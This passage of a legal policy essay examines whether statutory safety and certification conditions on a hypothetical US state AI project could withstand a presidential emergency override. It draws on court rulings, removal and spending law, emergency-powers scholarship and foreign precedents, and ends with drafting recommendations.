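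If the privilege removes evidence that either side needs, the judge may have to dismiss the case. Dismissal is less likely under Condition A, because the judge only needs to know whether the project deployed a model and whether the board certified it. But the government could argue that the model's existence is itself secret.

Judges also have limited power to review the president's own decisions. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to the president. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), it rejected an attempt to stop the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. It held that courts cannot review a decision that a statute leaves to the president's discretion, and that a president who exceeds his authority under a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution.

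These cases matter most when the safety statute contains a waiver clause. Without one, condition A leaves the president no discretion, and a plaintiff can sue the officials who carry out his order. The steel companies did this when they sued Secretary Sawyer rather than Truman. But the Administrative Procedure Act excludes "military authority exercised in the field in time of war", so the government would have a better defense if a combat unit were using the model.

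A plaintiff who wins may still get a narrow order. In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), a birthright citizenship case, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that federal judges probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions, which protect people who are not part of the case. A judge can grant only what the plaintiffs need. For the rejected benefit claimant, that might mean a human decision on one claim while the model keeps processing everyone else's. The ruling left open class actions and the power under the Administrative Procedure Act to set aside an agency's decision. Setting aside the decision would suit condition A better than a class action, because there is only one decision to deploy.

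### When judges did rule against a president

Judges have rejected claims of emergency, most prominently in the tariff case. The National Guard disputes are closer to an AI deployment because they involved military operations already under way or about to start. On 4 October 2025, Trump called up the Guard for Chicago. A judge blocked the deployment five days later, and in December the Supreme Court refused to lift the block because the government had not shown that the law allowed a call-up in that situation.

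Washington had less success in court. It sued in September 2025 over the National Guard troops who had arrived in August. On 20 November, in *District of Columbia v. Trump* (2025), a federal district judge in Washington ordered an end to the deployment, using both an injunction and the Administrative Procedure Act. She delayed the order so that the government could appeal. The appeals court suspended it before it took effect, citing the president's special role in the capital, and the troops stayed.

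Illinois and the city each had an obvious injury, and anyone could see soldiers on the street. A model running on a classified network would cause no obvious injury, and the public would not see it.

### Firing the board

A president who wants to avoid a lawsuit from the board can dismiss its members. In March 2025 Trump fired both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection laws, because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". One of the two members, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

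On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, who must be able to remove anyone exercising it on his behalf. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld the same limits on removing members of the same agency, the Federal Trade Commission. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, answered that the Constitution has no provision on removal and that the decision unsettled more than a century of practice.

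The ruling leaves some exceptions. On the same day, the Court upheld protection from removal for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court did not decide whether the rule applies to specialised courts such as the Tax Court, or to officials whom Congress has authorised a department head to appoint. Offices that exercise no executive power may also fall outside the rule.

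An AI certification board would not easily fit any of these. It has no history like the Federal Reserve's. A purely advisory board might count as exercising no executive power, but conditions A and C give this board a veto. The board could argue that it resembles a court because it would decide individual applications, and The Regulatory Review's *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service?* (2026) describes independence for adjudicators as an open question. But the majority in *Slaughter* counted the FTC's in-house adjudication as executive power.

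The board's best argument would be that the Court emphasized agencies that enforce the law against private parties, whereas the board would restrain only the government if the government owned the AI laboratory. The president would reply that a board able to stop his own project interferes with his control of the executive branch even more directly than the FTC did. That reply would probably persuade the present Court. Lower courts are still working out the limits of the Slaughter ruling. *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the D.C. Circuit was considering removals at two little-known boards.

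Dismissing board members would affect the sample conditions differently. Under condition A, an empty board can't issue a certificate, so deployment stays unlawful until the president finds replacements willing to sign. If the statute requires Senate confirmation, a Democratic Senate could reject them. Under condition C, an empty board can't halt a training run, so the president gains by leaving the seats vacant. Firing a single member can be enough to stop a board from acting. After Trump fired one member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, it had too few left to decide cases for most of that year.

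### Inspectors general and staff

Inspectors general investigate waste and lawbreaking inside federal agencies, so one might discover a secret deployment. On 24 January 2025 Trump fired 17 of them. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons, but he gave neither. The reason given in a two-sentence email was "changing priorities". Agency heads then cut off the inspectors' access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

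Eight of the fired watchdogs sued on 12 February. On 24 September Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, Government Executive reported in *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* (2025). She held that they had not suffered irreparable harm because the president could have given the required notice and removed them again 30 days later. The case was still open in July 2026. A board protected only by a notice requirement could expect a similar result, with a court ruling that the president broke the law but not ordering that its members get their access back.

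Ordinary civil servants have done rather better in court. In July 2026 the Fourth Circuit upheld an order requiring that fired intelligence officers be allowed to appeal (Law360, *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*). In October Judge Jesse Furman rejected "Article II" firings, in which the administration cites the president's constitutional power and skips the protections in civil service law. He said the administration's theory would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner 2026, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*).

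Engineers and the board's staff are the people most likely to know about a violation. If they are fired, they can appeal, but an appeal takes months and doesn't let them back into a classified laboratory. The government can also revoke their security clearances, and judges rarely review those decisions.

### Legal cover for those who obey

If the OLC has approved the order, staff who carry it out have little reason to fear prison, because the Justice Department is very unlikely to prosecute people for doing what it told them was lawful. In 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder announced that the department would not prosecute interrogators who had acted in good faith within earlier OLC advice, even though the Obama administration had withdrawn that advice.

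An OLC opinion also makes it harder for employees to refuse an order. In February 2025, Trump ordered executive branch employees to treat his and the attorney general's interpretations of the law as controlling. An engineer who read condition A correctly could still resign, but could not present that reading as the government's position.

A later administration could decide to prosecute, but the president might pardon everyone involved before leaving office. The president is also hard to prosecute because, in *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents absolute immunity for acts within their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts.

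### What Congress can find out

Congress can't enforce a condition if it doesn't know the president has broken it. Its members don't need a security clearance to receive classified information, but in practice the executive decides how many of them to brief, and may tell only a few leaders.

Control of Congress also affects enforcement. Around the end of November 2026, Republicans shut the House Intelligence Committee out of closed-door interviews with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Jim Himes, the Democrat set to lead the committee from January, said this "may delay getting to the truth", Gioino reported. Democrats won both chambers, so they will choose the witnesses and issue the subpoenas in the new Congress.

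A subpoena is a slow way to get information from an unwilling White House. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not question him until June 2021, after Trump had left office. The Justice Department normally decides whether to prosecute a witness for contempt of Congress.

### Whether Congress can cut off the money

Control of spending ought to be Congress's strongest check on the president. Ending an emergency takes two-thirds of both houses if the president vetoes the attempt, but either house can refuse to pass a funding bill. Congress could also forbid the project to spend money on deploying an uncertified model.

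The Antideficiency Act would reinforce that ban, since it prohibits officials from spending money that Congress has not appropriated. A willful violation can bring two years in prison and a $5,000 fine, but no prosecutor has ever brought a case. Agencies must report their own violations to the president and Congress, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO) explains in its *Fiscal Year 2025 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2026). GAO can publish a finding, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute.

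Trump tested this arrangement in October 2025. Congress had not passed that year's funding bills and the Pentagon had no money for military pay, so Trump ordered it to pay the troops from research funds left over from the previous year. The administration argued that those funds had a "reasonable, logical relationship" to pay and had not expired. Kogan (2025), a former Biden budget official, compared the payment to using a credit card in a shop where it isn't valid in *How Trump Violated the Law to Pay the Military*. Kogan also noted that Congress overwhelmingly supported paying the troops and could have passed a law to do it.

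Something uncomfortably similar might happen with AI. The president chose a violation that few people wanted to stop, and a model expected to protect the country from an attack could be just as popular. The money also came from the kind of account that might fund a state AI project. In 2025 Congress put more than $140 billion into defense research accounts, available for two years, so a project could continue for months on money already appropriated after Congress refused to provide more.

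The law professor David Super doubted that private plaintiffs could enforce the Act. In Roll Call's *Spending law unenforceable if the president wants to violate it* (2025), he said that withholding money "does not work if the administration is willing to spend money without valid appropriations". Even employees with standing might win only an order letting them refuse to make improper payments. Officials could also cite the Act's emergency exception to keep an AI project running when its funding lapsed.

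The president can also withhold money, including the board's. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets him ask Congress to cancel funding and hold the money for 45 days while it decides. In a "pocket rescission", he asks so late that the money expires before the 45 days end. The administration did this in 2025, and a trial court blocked it. The Supreme Court then let the withholding continue after the government argued that private groups cannot sue to enforce spending laws, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*.

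On 25 September 2026, the administration tried again to withhold about $800 million, five days before the money expired. Four days later, GAO concluded in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* that the president "may not force the expiration" of money Congress had approved, but this finding did not release the funds. The head of GAO can sue under the 1974 act. According to WBHM's *The White House rejects a watchdog finding that it's breaking the law*, GAO had not said it would sue when the White House rejected an earlier finding about money for electric vehicle charging.

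GAO's decisions can also come very late. *Application of the Antideficiency Act*, issued on 17 November 2026, concerned funds covered by a presidential message from almost 20 months earlier, in March 2025.

### A timeline for condition A

Suppose the president publicly orders the project to deploy an uncertified model, and someone with standing sues. Real cases give a rough idea of how long each step would take.

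| Step | At the speed of the steel case | At the speed of recent cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order to deploy | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Lawsuit | Day 1 | Day 5, as with Anthropic's suits |
| First ruling against the government | Day 22 | Day 82, using the 77 days between suit and ruling in the Washington Guard case |
| Higher court suspends the ruling | Day 22 | Day 149, using the 67 days in *Slaughter* |
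| Final decision | Day 55 | Day 429, using the 347 days between first and final rulings in *Slaughter* |

In the second column, the model is in use for about a year even if the project obeys the first ruling until a higher court suspends it. That ruling might never take effect, as happened in Washington. A judge could rule faster on a very clear violation, and the Chicago judge needed only five days. The plaintiff could also lose in the final decision. Slaughter won in the trial court in July 2025, but the Supreme Court suspended that ruling in September (*Trump v. Slaughter*, 2025) and ruled for the president the following June.

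Secrecy could add far more delay than the courts, since nobody can sue over a deployment they don't know about. Bush's surveillance programme stayed secret for more than four years.

### What a late ruling could still undo

The simplest remedy is a court order to stop using the model. If the model runs only on the project's own servers, officials can switch it off the same day. A judge can hold officials in contempt if they refuse, but the marshals who would arrest them work for the Justice Department, and the president can pardon criminal contempt.

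Copies of the weights are harder to recover. An injunction binds the defendants, their staff and people who knowingly help them, so it could reach an agency or contractor that had received the weights from the project, but not an allied government or a thief. Condition A would be almost impossible to restore once the weights had left the country.

The project may also have used the model to write software or train its successor. A court might then have to decide whether the ban on the first model covers the second. There is some precedent in the photo company Everalbum's 2021 settlement with the FTC, in which it agreed to delete both users' photos and the facial recognition models it had built from them. A judge would probably hesitate to order the deletion of a model that the military already relied on.

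Some consequences can be corrected case by case. An agency can reconsider benefit claims that the model rejected, provided it recorded which ones, but no ruling could reverse a military strike based on the model's advice.

Before the court reaches a final decision, the government may retire the model and ask the court to dismiss the case as moot. Judges can still decide a dispute that is likely to recur but always ends too quickly for a ruling. The plaintiff would have to show that the project was likely to deploy another uncertified model and affect them again.

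## Whether safety conditions should yield in an emergency

Courts and Congress may act too late to prevent an override, so whether the conditions hold depends largely on whether officials believe they should obey them in a crisis. Legal scholars have debated with new urgency since the attacks of 11 September 2001 whether officials should obey legal limits in an emergency. They mostly had detention and surveillance in mind, and some of their answers work less well for AI.

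Suppose intelligence agencies report that a rival state is three weeks from deploying a stronger model than any the United States has, and they expect the rival to use it to attack American power and banking networks. The state AI project has a new model that its engineers think could find and repair the weak points in those networks before the attack. The board has found nothing wrong with this model so far, but it has not certified the model and wants eight more weeks to test it.

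### Giving the executive room

In *Accommodating Emergencies*, the law professors Posner and Vermeule (2003) defend the "accommodation" view that judges should relax constitutional limits in an emergency so that the executive can act forcefully. On the opposing "strict" view, the same rules apply at all times, although a grave danger may give the government a better reason for its actions.

Critics of accommodation say that frightened people support bad policies, and that each crisis leaves the executive with more power than it had before. Posner and Vermeule reply that this second theory, the "ratchet", lacks a mechanism that would let power rise but stop it from falling. American emergency law arguably contains such a mechanism, because a president can declare a national emergency far more easily than Congress can end it.

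*Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), a later article by Posner and Vermeule, compares the responses to the 2001 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis. Congress gave the executive large new powers both times. Posner and Vermeule think this is almost inevitable, because legislators have little reason to prepare for a crisis and cannot move fast enough once it has begun. Officials therefore act first, often by reading old statutes creatively. After the Watergate scandal, Congress passed several laws to restrain presidents, including the National Emergencies Act, but they think these laws have mostly done little in a crisis because later Congresses did not want to enforce them. In *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009), Vermeule adds that the gaps exempting the executive from legal control cannot all be removed in practice.

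If this is right, the president will deploy the new model whatever condition A requires, and officials will mainly learn from a rigid rule to ignore the statute. Mortenson replies in *Law Matters, Even to the Executive* that the evidence shows law does constrain presidents. The Justice Department revolt of 2004, which led George W. Bush to change his surveillance programme, supports him. Some of Posner and Vermeule's evidence also points to limits on the executive. Congress cut back Bush's proposals substantially in 2001, and by 2008 his administration claimed less power because it had lost popularity and credibility. They attribute that change to politics rather than law, but a statute can affect the politics. A president who deploys a model in defiance of a certification law is likely to suffer more political damage than one who breaks no rule.

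Their argument about speed and knowledge also doesn't fully apply to AI. The president knows more than anyone outside the executive about what the rival is doing, but the board probably knows more about how the new model behaves.

### Breaking the law openly

Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, would keep condition A as it is and accept that a president might have to break it. On his theory, officials may act outside the law when they believe that obeying it would be disastrous, provided they admit what they did. The public then decides whether to approve, and since officials can't be sure that it will, breaking the law remains risky for them. Gross hopes this will preserve the rule for the future, whereas a court that stretched the law to permit the action would set a precedent.

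Something like this happened in the case of the *Flying Fish*, since Congress later covered the damages that Captain George Little owed.

Under Gross's theory, a president facing the rival crisis would deploy the model, announce that he had broken the law and ask Congress to ratify the decision. But the announcement would tell the rival about the model, which gives him a strong reason not to make it. A president who kept the decision secret, as Bush did with his surveillance programme, would not be following the theory. The president's pardon power and immunity also make the threat of punishment weaker than the theory requires.

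Another difficulty is that the public would judge the decision by its outcome. If an untested model had a one in ten chance of causing a disaster, nine presidents in ten who deployed one would look wise. The tenth could lose office or go to prison, but that would not repair the damage.

### Emergency powers that need growing support

In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) proposes letting the executive act at once but making the emergency harder to extend the longer it lasts. He rejects both permanent emergency powers and an absolute defense of ordinary rules. He thinks politicians will sacrifice civil liberties, and win applause for it, if respecting them paralyses the government.

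| Stage of the emergency | Vote needed in the legislature | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive acts alone | None | One week if the legislature is in session, otherwise two at most |
| First approval | Simple majority | Two or three months |
| Second approval | 60% | Two months |
| Third approval | 70% | Two months |
| Every later approval | 80% | Two months each time |

Under Ackerman's proposal, a president would need the votes of 80 of the 100 senators and 348 of the 435 representatives to continue an emergency after six or seven months, if both houses had to approve. At present, a president can continue one with the support of just over a third of one house. To stop presidents from letting an emergency lapse and declaring another, Ackerman would lower the majority needed for a new one only gradually, on the same timetable by which it had risen.

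A president who needs votes from the other party has a motive to hide embarrassing facts from it. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties most of the seats on the oversight committees, along with immediate access to all documents. The majority would choose each chair from three candidates the opposition proposed. In a state AI project, this would give the board's test results to the people with the most reason to read them critically.

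Ackerman designed the scheme for terrorist attacks and the detention of suspects, where the harm grows the longer a person is held. Deploying a model can do its worst harm in the first week. If someone steals the weights or the model damages a power grid, the size of the majority needed at the next vote hardly matters. The scheme suits a model that stays on the project's own servers, where officials can switch it off if a vote fails. In the rival crisis, the president could use such a model for a week and then ask for a simple majority. The board would finish its eight weeks of tests before the first 60% vote, so the rising majorities would matter only if the board refused the certificate or needed more time.

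### Rules that no emergency can suspend

In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), Tribe and Gudridge criticised talk of setting the Constitution aside in times of grave danger. Few legal systems keep every rule in force during an emergency, but many have a short list of rules that cannot be suspended.

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, lets a government depart from some of its duties when a publicly proclaimed emergency threatens "the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. The government may never depart from seven articles, which include the right to life and the bans on torture and slavery. The ban on torture also covers scientific experiments on people without their consent. The United States ratified the treaty in 1992 but declared that its main articles were not self-executing, so American courts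 do not enforce them directly.

Section 37 of South Africa's constitution includes a table showing how far certain rights remain protected in an emergency. Life and human dignity remain fully protected. Equality is protected only in part, chiefly by a ban on unfair discrimination on grounds such as race and sex. An emergency lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of members, and later ones need 60%. Courts may decide whether the declaration was valid, and Parliament may not use an emergency to excuse the state or its officials for unlawful acts.

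Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations that change almost any act of Parliament. The regulations expire after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them, though ministers can then make new ones. The regulations may not ban strikes, impose military service, or amend either the Human Rights Act 1998 or the part of the 2004 Act that sets these limits. If condition A were in an ordinary British statute, ministers could suspend it, because none of these limits would protect it.

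None of these lists includes a safety test for a new technology. They mostly prohibit things that are wrong in themselves, such as torture. Deploying an uncertified model is different, because the model might be safe. An absolute rule is therefore easier to defend when the board has tested a model and found it dangerous than when the board hasn't finished testing it, as in the rival crisis.

Even if officials cannot suspend a rule, legislators may be able to repeal it in a panic. In *Emergency Unamendability*, Albert and Roznai discuss constitutions that forbid amendment during an emergency, and point out that Bush's approval rating reached 90% after the 2001 attacks. Condition A would be an ordinary statute, so no such ban would protect it from repeal during an emergency.

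### Canada's test in court

Canada's Parliament wrote the Emergencies Act, which defines an emergency narrowly, to avoid the abuses of the older War Measures Act. The government first used the Emergencies Act on 14 February 2022. Protesters against COVID-19 rules had occupied central Ottawa with hundreds of vehicles, and others had blocked several border crossings. The government prohibited certain public assemblies and required banks to freeze some participants' accounts. It ended the emergency nine days later.

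In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of Canada's Federal Court ruled that the government had acted unlawfully in invoking the Emergencies Act. But he said that in the ministers' place he "may have agreed that it was necessary" to invoke it (Canadian Lawyer, *FCA upholds 2024 ruling that Liberal government unreasonably invoked Emergencies Act*). He also held that the Act's own safeguards, a parliamentary review and a public inquiry, did not replace review by judges (Torys, *Federal Court finds Emergencies Act orders exceed government’s powers*, 2024).

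The Federal Court of Appeal (2026) upheld his decision in January 2026. It found that the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that a national emergency existed as the Act defines one, or that existing laws could not resolve the situation. The government had serious evidence. Ottawa's police chief had said there might be no policing solution, and police in Alberta had seized 14 firearms. But the court also noted that police had reopened the Ambassador Bridge, Canada's busiest border crossing, the day before the declaration, after an ordinary court injunction.

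*Not Such an Emergency* (Administrative Law Matters, 2026) observes that common law courts have usually deferred to governments on whether an emergency exists. The Canadian judges had a definition of an emergency to apply, but the US National Emergencies Act does not provide one. Under a law like Canada's, a president in the rival crisis would have to explain why ordinary steps would not work, such as asking the board to certify a limited use or Congress to grant an exception.

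The explanation might come too late to affect the deployment. The docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) shows that the Supreme Court of Canada agreed in October to hear the government's appeal. Written arguments are due as late as May 2027, more than five years after the nine-day emergency.

### Whether to deploy the model

The best case for deploying starts with the danger of waiting. If the rival attacks in three weeks, the certificate will arrive five weeks late. Congress wrote condition A without knowing about this threat, and most of its members might want an exception. The board may also be too cautious, because it will take the blame for an accident but very little for a delay. The project could limit the risk by using the model only to look for weaknesses in a few networks.

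People who favor waiting can answer that deploying an untested model does not make the rival's model weaker. The untested model helps only if it repairs more than it breaks, and a model with access to a power grid's controls could cause the blackout it was supposed to prevent. Engineers could start the repairs with models the board has already certified. If the rival learns of the deployment, it may cut its own testing short.

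The exception could also become routine. When two countries are close competitors, one of them is nearly always a few weeks from releasing a better model. If a report of an upcoming rival release were enough to set condition A aside, the condition would rarely apply to the models it matters most for.

The report could also be wrong. In the late 1950s American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, but by September 1961 they had used satellite photographs to cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Intelligence agencies can also underestimate a rival's progress. In 1949 they thought the first Soviet atomic bomb would most likely come in 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one that August.

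This uncertainty favours waiting, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the report has a 50% chance of being right and that, if it is, deploying now would reduce the chance of a crippling attack by 10 percentage points. Deploying now then reduces the overall chance by 5 points, so the project should wait if skipping the remaining tests adds more than 5 points to the chance of an equally bad accident. These numbers are invented, and officials would have only rough guesses. But the country bears the added risk of an accident whether or not the report is right, and benefits only if it is. The president also needs the board's help to estimate the accident risk, so excluding the board would make the decision worse as well as unlawful.

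Officials might exaggerate the threat or lie about it. *Manufactured Emergencies*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, argues that judges who have reason to suspect this should stop deferring to the government and examine the facts, even when it invokes national security. That would help against a dishonest report if a case reached court in time, but it would help less against an honest mistake, which may be more common.

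On these facts, the case for waiting is stronger for a broad release or any use that gives the model control of important systems. The case for proceeding is strongest for a narrow defensive use that the project can reverse within minutes. But a narrow use is also quicker to test, so the board might be able to approve it within the three weeks.

### Stopping a model and skipping a check

Emergency power can also make a project safer. If a model starts attacking outside networks, someone needs to switch it off immediately, without a hearing. Officials can have that power without also having the power to skip certification. Both let them act quickly, but they usually lead to different kinds of mistake. If the board wrongly halts a training run under condition C, the project loses time and money but can restart from a saved copy, whereas the president may not be able to reverse the harm from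 wrongly deploying a dangerous model.

In practice, aviation law treats imposing a safety restriction differently from lifting one. In March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order after two crashes. The aircraft could not carry passengers again in the United States until the agency approved changes to its design 20 months later.

Medicine provides the best argument against making the distinction absolute. US law lets the Food and Drug Administration authorise drugs and vaccines in an emergency before it fully approves them. It did this for two COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, after large trials, and a flat ban on early use would have led to many deaths. It also authorised hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 in March 2020, and withdrew the authorisation in June after concluding that the drug was unlikely to work. The agency lowered the standard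 of evidence in both cases, but it still made the decision itself. The equivalent for condition A would be for the board to issue a provisional certificate more quickly, not for the president to proceed without one.

The difference between ordering a stop and skipping safety conditions also shrinks when the stop lasts for months while a rival advances, or when people depend on the model that officials switch off. A government can misuse the power to order a stop, too. A president could punish a laboratory whose politics he disliked with an order like the one that led Anthropic to shut down two models in June 2026.

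Even so, Congress can preserve a power to stop models in an emergency without letting anyone skip the safety conditions. Condition A forbids deploying uncertified models but doesn't require anyone to deploy certified ones. A president who directs the state AI project can therefore switch off its models at any time without an emergency power, even if the statute has no waiver clause. An emergency power to stop models matters more for the board, which does not run the project, and for stopping models at private laboratories, which the president does not run. The president could still fall back on the commander-in-chief argument.

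The main practical difficulty is that officials can describe a decision to proceed as a decision to stop. They might switch off a certified model because of a newly discovered flaw, replace it with an uncertified one, and call this a safety measure. Condition A would still require a certificate for the replacement. Officials might also order outside evaluators to end a test on the grounds that it was dangerous, using a power to stop activity to override condition B.

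## How to draft conditions that survive an emergency

Congress can block most of the legal ways around a safety condition by reusing wording from other statutes. Presidents have got around several of those earlier clauses, so drafters can also learn from the clauses' history where each one is weak.

### Ruling out other laws

The obvious model for a clause that stops other laws from overriding the conditions is the surveillance law's exclusivity clause, which since 2008 has allowed exceptions only by "express statutory authorization". The word "express" matters, as the looser wording of the Non-Detention Act of 1971 shows. That act forbids the government to imprison a citizen "except pursuant to an Act of Congress". In *Hamdi*, the Supreme Court's lead opinion accepted the 2001 authorization of military force as such an act, although the authorization did not mention detention.

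The clause for condition A should name the laws a president's lawyers would try first: the DPA, IEEPA, the National Emergencies Act (NEA), Public Law 85-804 and section 2808 of title 10. The NEA grants no powers of its own, so the clause should also cover every power that a national emergency makes available.

If the clause names five laws, government lawyers can argue that Congress deliberately left out a sixth, such as the wartime law on seizing plants. The list therefore has to end with "or any other law".

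Congress could also override the conditions with a later law. It renews the Defense Production Act every few years, for example, and a renewal might apply "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 guards against this by covering every later federal statute unless that statute "explicitly excludes such application by reference to this chapter". If condition A had a similar rule, a later law would have to name the condition to override it, so a general authorization of force against a rival state would not be enough.

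But one Congress cannot bind the next, as the Supreme Court explained in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012). Edward Dorsey sold 5.5 grams of crack cocaine in 2008. Before a judge sentenced him, Congress raised the amount that triggered a mandatory prison term from 5 grams to 28. An 1871 law preserves old penalties for old crimes unless the new law "expressly" provides otherwise, and the new drug law did not. The Court still applied the lighter rule to Dorsey, by five votes to four, holding that Congress may depart from an earlier Congress's rule "either expressly or by implication as it chooses". A court would probably use a naming rule to read vague later laws narrowly, but would not let it defeat a later law that plainly permitted the deployment.

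The executive branch has gone further than the courts. Under the War Powers Resolution, a funding law authorises hostilities only if it specifically states that it does. Congress funded the 1999 air war over Kosovo without including such a statement, but in 2000 the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) concluded that the funding had still authorised the bombing. A state AI project would get new money every year, and government lawyers could cite each new funding law in the same way.

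### Removing the protection for companies that obey

Under the DPA, a private contractor has more to fear from refusing an unlawful order than from obeying it. The safety statute should therefore provide that section 707, the DPA's liability shield, does not cover a breach of the conditions. Congress wrote a similar partial shield in 2005 for companies that make pandemic drugs and vaccines. The companies are immune from most lawsuits, but people can still sue them in federal court in Washington over death or serious injury caused by "willful misconduct".

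If Congress only removed the liability shield, a contractor ordered to breach a safety condition would risk prosecution for refusing and a penalty for obeying. The statute should also require contractors to reject any such order. Commerce Department regulations already require suppliers to reject a rated order if they cannot meet its delivery date.

The size of the penalty and who collects it also matter. The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill on private AI developers, would fine a company up to $10 million a day for violating an emergency safety order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). The DPA's maximum fine is $10,000. The bill also lets state attorneys general seek penalties for breaches of its reporting and verification rules. A president can tell the Justice Department not to pursue a fine but has no such power over state attorneys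 general.

A government agency could still defeat the penalty by promising under Public Law 85-804 to pay it, so the statute must also forbid such promises. None of this helps if the government owns the laboratory and no company is involved.

### A short exit that closes by itself

A president facing a real attack needs a lawful way to act quickly. Without one, he is more likely to claim that the Constitution lets him ignore the statute.

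The best model is the law on covert action, meaning secret operations abroad that the government intends to deny. The president must find in writing that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. If there is no time to write the finding first, officials must record the decision and put it in a written finding within 48 hours. A finding cannot approve a past operation or permit anyone to violate a statute. The president must normally tell Congress's intelligence committees before the operation starts, although in extraordinary circumstances he may tell only eight congressional leaders.

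Congress wrote much of this in 1991 because Ronald Reagan had bypassed an earlier version. In January 1986 he signed a finding in which he approved arms sales to Iran and told the CIA not to inform Congress. Members learned of the sales that November, after a Lebanese magazine reported them. A duty to notify Congress works only if officials carry it out, so the project should also have to send the finding directly to the certification board.

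The president should have to sign the finding personally. Title III of the DPA already requires the president to make some decisions "on a non-delegable basis", and H.R. 7688, a U.S. House bill, would use the same phrase for extensions of civilian rationing. Requiring a personal signature stops a president from leaving the decision to an official he can later blame.

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes a section of the annual defense law that gives the Pentagon 30 days to report to Congress that it has waived its own policy on autonomous weapons. The report must be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary, and must give the reason for the waiver, the weapon it covers and how long it will last. The same contents would suit a report on an AI waiver, but a model can do a great deal of harm in 30 days, so notice for condition A should arrive within hours.

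The exit should then expire unless Congress passes a law to extend it. The law on Washington's police works this way: a president can use the city's police for federal purposes for 48 hours, or up to 30 days if he notifies the relevant committees, and only Congress can extend that. Donald Trump invoked the power on 11 August 2025, and it lapsed in September because Congress did not act. But the National Guard troops he had deployed under other laws stayed in the city. An expiry date is therefore useful only if the exclusivity clause already prevents the president from using other laws to do the same thing.

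Automatic expiry also avoids the ban on legislative vetoes in *Chadha*. If the permission ends on a fixed date, Congress does not have to act to end it, and the president has to persuade both houses to extend it.

Several bills would apply the same idea to national emergencies. Senator Mike Lee's ARTICLE ONE Act, first introduced in 2019, would end an emergency after 30 days unless both houses approved it, and would require another vote for each yearly renewal. It would also limit a president's ability to declare the same emergency again after Congress had failed to approve it. A Senate committee voted 12 to 2 for the bill in July 2019, but the full Senate never voted on it. In December 2021 the House voted 220 to 208 for a broader reform package with a similar rule, but it also stalled in the Senate.

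Reform of this kind would help against section 2808 and Public Law 85-804, because both depend on a national emergency. It would not affect a rated order under the DPA. The ARTICLE ONE Act also leaves the old rules in place for emergencies that rest only on IEEPA, so it would do little for the foreign evaluators in condition B.

### A ban on spending

In 1992 Congress used a spending ban to restrict a weapons programme that the government ran itself. No money from any law, in any year, could pay for a nuclear test unless the test met new limits. Congress banned all testing for nine months, then allowed only a small number of tests until the end of September 1996, and none after that unless another country tested first. President George H. W. Bush objected to the limits but signed the bill, which also funded a particle accelerator in his home state of Texas. The government obeyed the limits.

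Under that law, the ban would end after a public event instead of a presidential finding. India and Pakistan set off nuclear devices in May 1998, which lifted it. Such a trigger would work less well for AI, because nobody can detect a rival's secret deployment as reliably as seismographs can detect a nuclear explosion on the other side of the world.

Narrower bans have failed. In 1984 Congress barred the CIA, the Pentagon and any agency "involved in intelligence activities" from spending money to support rebels in Nicaragua. White House staff kept supporting them with Saudi money and profits from arms sales to Iran, and some officials argued that the ban did not cover the National Security Council. A ban for condition A should therefore apply to everyone in the government and to resources from any source, since an AI company might otherwise donate the computing power.

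A president may also claim that a spending ban is unconstitutional. In 2011 Congress barred the White House science office from spending money on bilateral activities with China. The science office spent about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials anyway, after the Office of Legal Counsel had advised that Congress could not use the ban to control diplomacy. The Government Accountability Office found that the science office had broken the law.

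The practical weakness is that if the project already owns the chips and employs the staff, the only extra cost of running a finished model may be electricity. Congress can respond by penalising officials personally. Its spending laws already forbid agencies to pay the salary of an official who stops employees from talking to members of Congress. Congress can also withhold something the department wants. Field lists a section of the Senate's current defense bill that limits a centralised Pentagon capability for commercial purchasing until the department strengthens its standards.

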